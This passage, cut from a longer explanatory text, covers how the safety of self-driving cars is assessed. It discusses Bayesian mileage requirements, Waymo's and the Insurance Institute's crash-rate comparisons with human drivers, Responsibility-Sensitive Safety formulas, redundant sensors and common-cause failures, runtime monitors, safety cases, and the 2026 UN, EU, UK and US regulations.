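- With probability θ, the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
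- The rate can't be lower than a floor of one in 10¹⁵, because of unavoidable events such as a burst tyre.

Suppose the car has driven n miles without a death, and the claim is that its death rate is below p. The least favourable prior then puts all its probability on two values. The share θ goes on ε itself, the highest rate that the stated belief allows. The rest goes just above p, because a car that barely fails to meet the claim is the one most likely to produce a clean record anyway. The odds that the claim is true are then approximately

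odds = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The table shows how far cars must drive to support the claim that they match the 2013 human rate, when the goal is a rate 100 times lower. Zhao and colleagues report the results for 10% and 90%, and the other two results follow from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Starting odds | Factor needed | Miles without a death |
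|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 | 273 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1 | None |

The method prevents an assessor from adding optimism through the shape of the prior, but it doesn't show whether the stated belief is justified. A developer who is already 95% sure of having built a car 100 times safer than a human driver doesn't need to drive any test miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on evidence such as the verification of simple safety monitors that can stop the car, and on how often similar systems were free of faults. A regulator would have to examine that evidence closely, since in the 90% case most of the confidence comes from it. Clean miles also can't support any claim stricter than the goal, because the stated belief gives no reason to think the car is safer than the goal.

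By the same method, a single death raises the distance needed for parity from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million for a classical calculation with one death. The belief that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human includes the possibility that it is nearly perfect, with a death rate at the floor. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% probability there, because one death is overwhelming evidence against a nearly perfect car. The result therefore depends on the floor, which hardly mattered when there were no deaths. If the floor were one in 10¹² instead of one in 10¹⁵, the distance would be about 920 million miles.

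### A new city or a new version

Both methods assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues also analyze the case where a developer moves a car to a second city, or replaces its software, after 69 million miles without a death. The assessor still has 90% prior confidence in the original car, but must also state how likely it is that the car is no worse in the new city or with the new software.

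If that is certain, the old miles count in full and the car needs no more of them. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles without a death to support parity under the new conditions. With 80% confidence, it needs around 170 million, more than twice as many as the original car needed. (One sentence in the paper describes these miles as support for a car 100 times safer than humans, but the formulas are for parity.)

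The increase occurs despite 80% confidence that the new city is no worse, because the assessor has stated no separate belief about how safe the car is there. The least favourable prior therefore gives a 20% probability to a car that is nearly perfect in the old city and slightly worse than a human driver in the new one. Such a car would be expected to have a clean record in the old city, so no amount of driving there can rule it out.

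Too many clean miles in the old city can increase the number required in the new one. After ten billion, the formula requires about 258 million in the new city. A record that clean fits a nearly perfect car better than one only 100 times safer than a human, and under this prior the nearly perfect car is the one that may do badly after the move. Independent evidence about the new city can help more than further driving in the old one. If it gave the developer 90% confidence in the car there, the car would need only 69 million miles, even without counting its earlier ones.

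### Waymo's record

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, close to the RAND minimum. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It finds 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

These percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024, and about three serious crashes instead of 58. If the human figures are exact, the 95% intervals for the reductions are 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. Sampling error therefore can't explain either result, though the serious crashes are thinly spread across cities:

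| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's serious crashes | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, relative to the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 50% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | 19% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |

Waymo lists the reduction as 100% in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record.

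### The Insurance Institute's count

Teoh and colleagues studied an earlier period, from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. Their main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. For most of that time, federal rules made companies report any physical contact, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that the law requires them to. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

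The comparison includes 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes on public roads. This gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with non-fatal injuries were 81% less frequent (interval 68% to 89%). In seven of the 64 crashes, nobody recorded whether anyone was injured or how severely. If all seven injured someone, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72%.

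The intervals don't include uncertainty about the researchers' judgement of which crashes to count, which has a large effect on the rate. They counted 64 crashes but were sure about only 25, and classed the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 gives a rate 88% below the human one, while counting all 372, including those they left out, gives a rate 83% above it. That second comparison would be unfair to the self-driving cars, because human drivers rarely report scrapes. As a check, the researchers looked for mentions of police involvement in the reports, and found them for 68% of the crashes they were sure about, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of those they left out. They conclude that they probably counted too many self-driving crashes rather than too few.

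Small groups of crashes give much less information. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate according to the paper, or 4% according to IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That estimate is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 3.7 times the human rate. For cyclists, the estimate is 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's larger and more recent data, nine crashes injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

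None of this covers other companies. The researchers also counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a former competitor, but Cruise published no suitable mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate its crash rate.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

The two studies use very different human crash rates for San Francisco. Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises its benchmark by a factor of 1.47. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, since denser areas tend to have more crashes, while the IIHS study averages over the whole urban area. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap, so most of the rest probably comes from the choice of area.

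Dropping that correction would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 74%. A harsher comparison, between Waymo's own figure of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the uncorrected human rate of 1.49 from the IIHS study, gives a reduction of 55%. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

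A simpler mistake is to compare a self-driving fleet's crash rate, which counts each of its vehicles that crashes, with the national rate of crashes. In 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Using the lower figure would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

Reporting rules also differ between states. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent reporting. Arizona required police reports for damage above $300, while California's threshold was $1,000. Arizona's human crash rate may therefore include more minor crashes.

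Empty cars are another complication, because nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the reduction, though it doesn't show how much they contribute.

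Streetsblog USA also considers the average human driver too low a bar. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". In simulation, Waymo compares its system with a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A stricter benchmark would also require more miles. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If sober drivers had a death rate 41% lower than the average, the minimum mileage needed to show parity would rise from 275 million to about 466 million.

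### What the record says about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. It doesn't list fatal crashes separately but includes them in its count of serious crashes, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal, leaving aside any for which it couldn't get a police report. At the IIHS study's rate of 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance.

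| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 15% |

The record would support a claim of parity with human drivers at 95% confidence if it included zero or one fatal crash, but not two or three. Even with zero or one, the claim would depend on a human fatal-crash rate that may be too high for the streets where Waymo drives. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and low-speed crashes kill fewer people whoever is driving.

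Three serious crashes are too few to show whether deaths have fallen by 95%, as serious injuries have. A system could avoid most of the crashes that humans have but add a rare, deadly kind that humans don't. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human errors, but every crash in the set began with a human driver, so the set can't include one like the crash in Tempe, which happened because the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian.

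Takeovers by safety drivers are much more frequent than deaths, so it takes far fewer miles to estimate their rate precisely. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn against using them as a measure of safety. If takeovers were the measure, developers could lower the rate without making the car safer. Safety drivers may also trust the software more as it improves and pay less attention, so they may miss moments when they need to take over.

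### Changed software and changed roads

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software. Waymo defends pooling them on the grounds that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part and that recent miles make up most of the total. The pooled data show how the service has affected road safety so far, but they are a weak check on the latest version. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and had driven a tenth of the miles, the pooled rate would rise by only 10%.

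By the 3/n rule, a single release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or 275 million without a death, to show parity with human drivers by itself. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, a release running on every car could pass the test for serious crashes in about a month. The test for deaths would take 16 months, and the company would probably have replaced the software by then. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, objects to mileage evidence partly for this reason.

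Some conditions are missing from the record. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data consists of annual averages.

The published comparisons also exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a separate comparison. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026, and its crash rates on city streets can't show when it would be safe to resume. The method of Zhao and colleagues treats a freeway like a new city, so the earlier miles help only as far as an assessor is confident that the car is no more dangerous there. That is hard to argue because a collision at 65 mph is much more likely to kill than one at city speeds. If the cars return with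 revised software, the assessor will also need confidence in the new version.

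## Safety rules, independent channels and the safety case

Mobileye's objection to mileage evidence dates from 2017, when its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed an alternative in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They give the planner rules that it may never break, and prove that a car obeying them cannot cause a collision as long as its sensors are right. Statistics are then needed mainly for the sensors, and they also propose a way to reduce sensor testing.

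### The argument against proof by mileage

They put the human death rate at one per million hours of driving. They assume the public will accept self-driving cars only if the rate is a thousand times lower, or one per billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours comes to 30 billion miles. They argue that even a one-line change to the planning software would restart the count of miles, because nobody could know whether it had introduced a new fault.

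Thirty billion miles would be too few. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence requires about 90 billion miles, which would take Waymo's fleet about 450 years at its spring 2026 pace.

The thousandfold improvement is an assumption about what the public will accept, and the argument is much weaker without it. For parity with human drivers, the same calculation gives 90 million miles, and Waymo has driven three times as many. RAND's minimum of 275 million is higher because RAND starts from a lower human death rate. Restarting the count after every change is also the strictest possible rule. An assessor with good evidence that a change is harmless can carry over part of the earlier record. Assessors can therefore use mileage to compare a fleet with human drivers over several years, but not to show that each new release stays below one death per billion hours.

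Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't accept simulated miles as a substitute for road miles. A simulator that reproduces real traffic accurately with one planner may not do so with another. If the new planner occasionally makes a strange move that confuses human drivers, the simulated drivers may not react as people would.

### A safe following distance

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five rules of careful driving into formulas. A car must not hit the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

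For the first rule, suppose the car in front suddenly brakes. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The two cars do not collide if the gap at the start is at least

safe distance = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or more, and the front car at B or less. The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. A negative result counts as zero.

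These are the results for two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2 m/s²:

| Assumption | Response time | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 29 m |
| Slower response | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 44 m |
| Weaker brakes behind | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| Stronger brakes behind | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 13 m |
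| Stronger brakes in front | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | No limit | 54 m |

If the rear car keeps a gap of 29 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the guarantee no longer holds. If the rear car also responds as badly as the formula allows, it hits the stopped front car at about 25 km/h. A developer could avoid this by assuming the front car can stop instantly, but the rear car would then leave a 2.7-second gap, which other drivers would keep moving into. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits because the choice determines both how safe the car is and how much it holds up traffic.

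### What the proof covers

The proof is by induction. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car still has enough room to respond and brake, so it either restores a safe gap or stops without hitting anything. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

A similar formula covers sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only when they are too close in both directions. The car checks each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration, so it doesn't have to search through combinations of their possible actions.

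The planner can still use sampled forecasts to choose among the manoeuvres that the rules allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would let a car without priority enter a junction if the vehicle with priority can stop in time. In the earlier left-turn example, the oncoming car was 45 m away and travelling at 12 m/s. With a one-second response, the same acceleration limit and braking of 5 m/s², the oncoming car needs about 33 m to stop, so the rule allows the other car to turn. But the planner's samples gave a 5.9% chance that the gap would close completely, which is a good reason to wait.

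If all road users follow the rules, there are no collisions. If only the self-driving car follows them, other drivers can still hit it, but the car won't be at fault as the rules define it. For example, when the car is surrounded by vehicles on a motorway, no rule it follows could prevent one of them from swerving into it.

This guarantee holds only if the car locates everyone correctly and brakes as hard as the formula assumes. For most of the approach in Tempe, Uber's software treated the pedestrian as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. The rules would not have required a planner to brake in either case.

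Other road users must also stay within the assumed limits, which is a particular problem when the car can't see them. RSS assumes that a hidden pedestrian won't come out faster than a set speed. If someone could be standing behind the van, 2 m from the car's path, the car must be able to stop before they reach it. With a half-second response and braking of 5 m/s², the car can pass at about 17 km/h if it assumes a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, but must slow to 3 km/h if it assumes a run at 3 m/s. The guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out faster than the assumed speed.

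A safety claim about injured pedestrians therefore still needs an estimate of how often people break the assumed limits. Engineers can get this estimate from recordings of ordinary traffic, and a new software release doesn't require new recordings unless it changes how people behave around the car.

### Three sensing channels

To reduce the testing needed for perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separate subsystems based on different technologies. Each one classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority, so it misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it.

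Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with a probability of at most p in an hour of driving. If the failures are approximately independent, the probability that two particular subsystems both miss one is at most cp², where c is 1 for fully independent failures and higher if they tend to fail together. There are three possible pairs, and the same calculation applies to false alarms that make the car brake hard for no reason. The total is

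P(dangerous sensing error) ≤ 6cp²

With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, this gives 0.6 in a billion, which meets their target of one in a billion. They conclude that each subsystem needs on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence requires about 300,000 error-free hours for each subsystem, compared with three billion for testing the combined system directly.

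### When the channels fail together

Now suppose that 1% of each subsystem's misses come from one cause that affects all three, such as the same error in a shared map. That cause makes the whole system miss a danger once in ten million hours:

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is 100 times the target and more than 300 times the contribution from independent misses (3 × 10⁻¹⁰). Improving the subsystems separately would barely change the total. Meeting the target requires that fewer than one in 10,000 of a subsystem's misses have a shared cause.

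The proposed tests would probably not reveal the problem, because the shared cause has only a 3% chance of producing even one miss in 300,000 hours. Showing by testing alone that such causes occur less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of driving, which the three subsystems were supposed to make unnecessary.

Subsystems can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some conditions are harder for all of them. Suppose subsystems fail only in fog, and 1% of driving hours are foggy. A subsystem that fails once in 1,000 foggy hours fails once in 100,000 hours overall. Even if two such subsystems fail independently in fog, both will fail in one foggy hour in a million, or one hour in 100 million overall, which makes c equal to 100.

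Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to expect c to be low. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. They add that a car will slow down if its lidar reports many obstacles. These are plausible arguments for using different sensors, but the paper doesn't measure c.

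An experiment gives some reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran each program on a million inputs, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Small student programs differ greatly from a camera and a radar, which work on different physical principles. But the software that interprets the two sensors may share engineers, a specification or training data, and the difference in physics does not protect against errors from these shared sources. Redundancy can still be worthwhile when failures overlap. In the shared-map example, three subsystems together miss a danger 100 times less often than one does, though a developer who assumed independence would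 claim an improvement of more than 30,000 times.

### Checking the assumptions while driving

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks, as the car drives, whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. It might check that the sensors agree, that the gap ahead is safe, or that the rain is light enough for the system to handle. If a check fails, the car can slow down or stop in a safe condition, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) calls a minimal risk manoeuvre.

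A monitor can be much simpler than the planner, so engineers may be able to verify it thoroughly. But it needs its own source of information to catch errors in the planner's perception. Suppose a car makes one dangerous decision in 100,000 hours, and half of these happen because perception missed someone. A monitor that used the same perception and caught 99% of the other errors would reduce the rate only to about one in 200,000 hours. If it had separate sensors and caught 99% of both kinds of error, the rate would fall to one in ten million hours.

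False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it checks ten times a second and each check has a one in a million chance of a false alarm, the car will brake or stop needlessly about once every 28 hours. In Tempe, Uber's safeguard against false alarms used up most of the time left before the collision.

### Putting the evidence together

A safety case combines all this evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It starts with a main claim, such as that the car injures a pedestrian in fewer than one in a million left turns. The developer breaks this down into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the smaller claims together support the main one.

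| Evidence | What it can support for the left turn | What the developer still has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and code checks | The planner never accepts a gap that the rules forbid | Other road users stay within the assumed limits |
| Track tests | The car brakes hard enough on a wet road and detects a dummy beside a van | The dummy and the track are similar enough to a real street |
| Simulation | Failures are rare across millions of varied turns | The simulator's bias is small enough |
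| Road data | Hidden pedestrians are as rare as assumed, and injuries are below an upper bound | The streets and the software have not changed too much |
| Runtime monitors | The car stops when it detects that an assumption has failed | The monitor doesn't miss the same things as the planner |
| Process evidence | Engineers record faults, fix them and repeat the tests | A careful process has produced a safe car |

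Several of the arguments in the last column cannot naturally be given a probability, and the doubts about them add up. A safety case sets out these arguments so that a reviewer can look for the weakest one, but even a long, well-organised safety case can depend on a poor estimate.

### What the standards ask for

The standards leave most of the numbers to the developer. Liu and colleagues summarise UL 4600 as a set of methods for assessing an automated vehicle's whole safety case. In their summary, Waymo's approach divides hazards into those from the system's architecture, those from its behaviour, and those that arise in service.

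| Approach | Numbers | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Sets no maximum crash rate | Whether the safety case is complete and convincing |
| ISO 21448 | Asks for an acceptance criterion and validation targets derived from it | Which rate is acceptable, and whether the tests represent real use |
| Waymo | Publishes its crash rates in service beside those of human drivers | Whether the remaining risk of a new release is reasonable |

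An outsider can use ISO 21448 to check whether the validation targets follow from the acceptance criterion, but the standard does not determine whether the accepted rate is low enough.

Liu and colleagues object that companies disclose little about how they test and that there is no systematic programme of independent testing. They want outside testers to treat the car as a black box and measure its crash rate before large-scale deployment. Independent testing would make it harder for a developer to choose favourable scenarios, but the measured crash rate would still include the simulator's bias. Testers who can't see inside the car would also struggle to find a cause of failure that its sensors share. Regulators therefore have reason to ask for both an independent test and a safety case.

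### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). The rules include a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Countries with different systems, such as the United States, can base their own rules on a separate Global Technical Regulation.

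UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. They must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. After deployment, they must monitor and report on its performance, and each vehicle must record safety data.

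Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the draft technical regulation. In session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to define a "competent and careful" driver, as long as they explain their method. This would give them a lot of freedom, because the crash rate for such drivers is not known. A manufacturer can compare its system with a model of a careful driver in simulated scenarios, but the result depends on the model's reaction time and braking, much as RSS depends on its assumed limits.

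The UN Regulation, which will be Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under the official notice (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

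### The EU, the UK and the US

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that travel a predefined route between fixed points, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must state its acceptance criteria, show that the system meets them, and declare that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This standard is easier to meet than one based on a careful driver.

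EU rules also limit how many vehicles manufacturers can put on the road. The limit under the small-series scheme is 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of European law. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), came into force on 24 March 2026. It removed the limit for automated valet parking, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports. Parking is a sensible place to start because low speeds make severe injuries less likely.

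The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Gardner expects the UN rules to help remove obstacles to deployment in the UK.

The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which were written mainly for vehicles with human drivers and do not test how well an automated system drives. In early 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft UN technical regulation to help decide the US position. The UN's adoption of that regulation doesn't by itself change US law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 existing standards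 apply to automated vehicles and other new designs.

Federal oversight therefore depends heavily on what happens after deployment. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) proposed extending mandatory crash reporting for three years, with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. The Insurance Institute's comparison of Waymo with human drivers relied on such reports. If companies no longer have to report some minor crashes, researchers will have less irrelevant data to sort through but will find it harder to check whether a company has left out crashes that should count.
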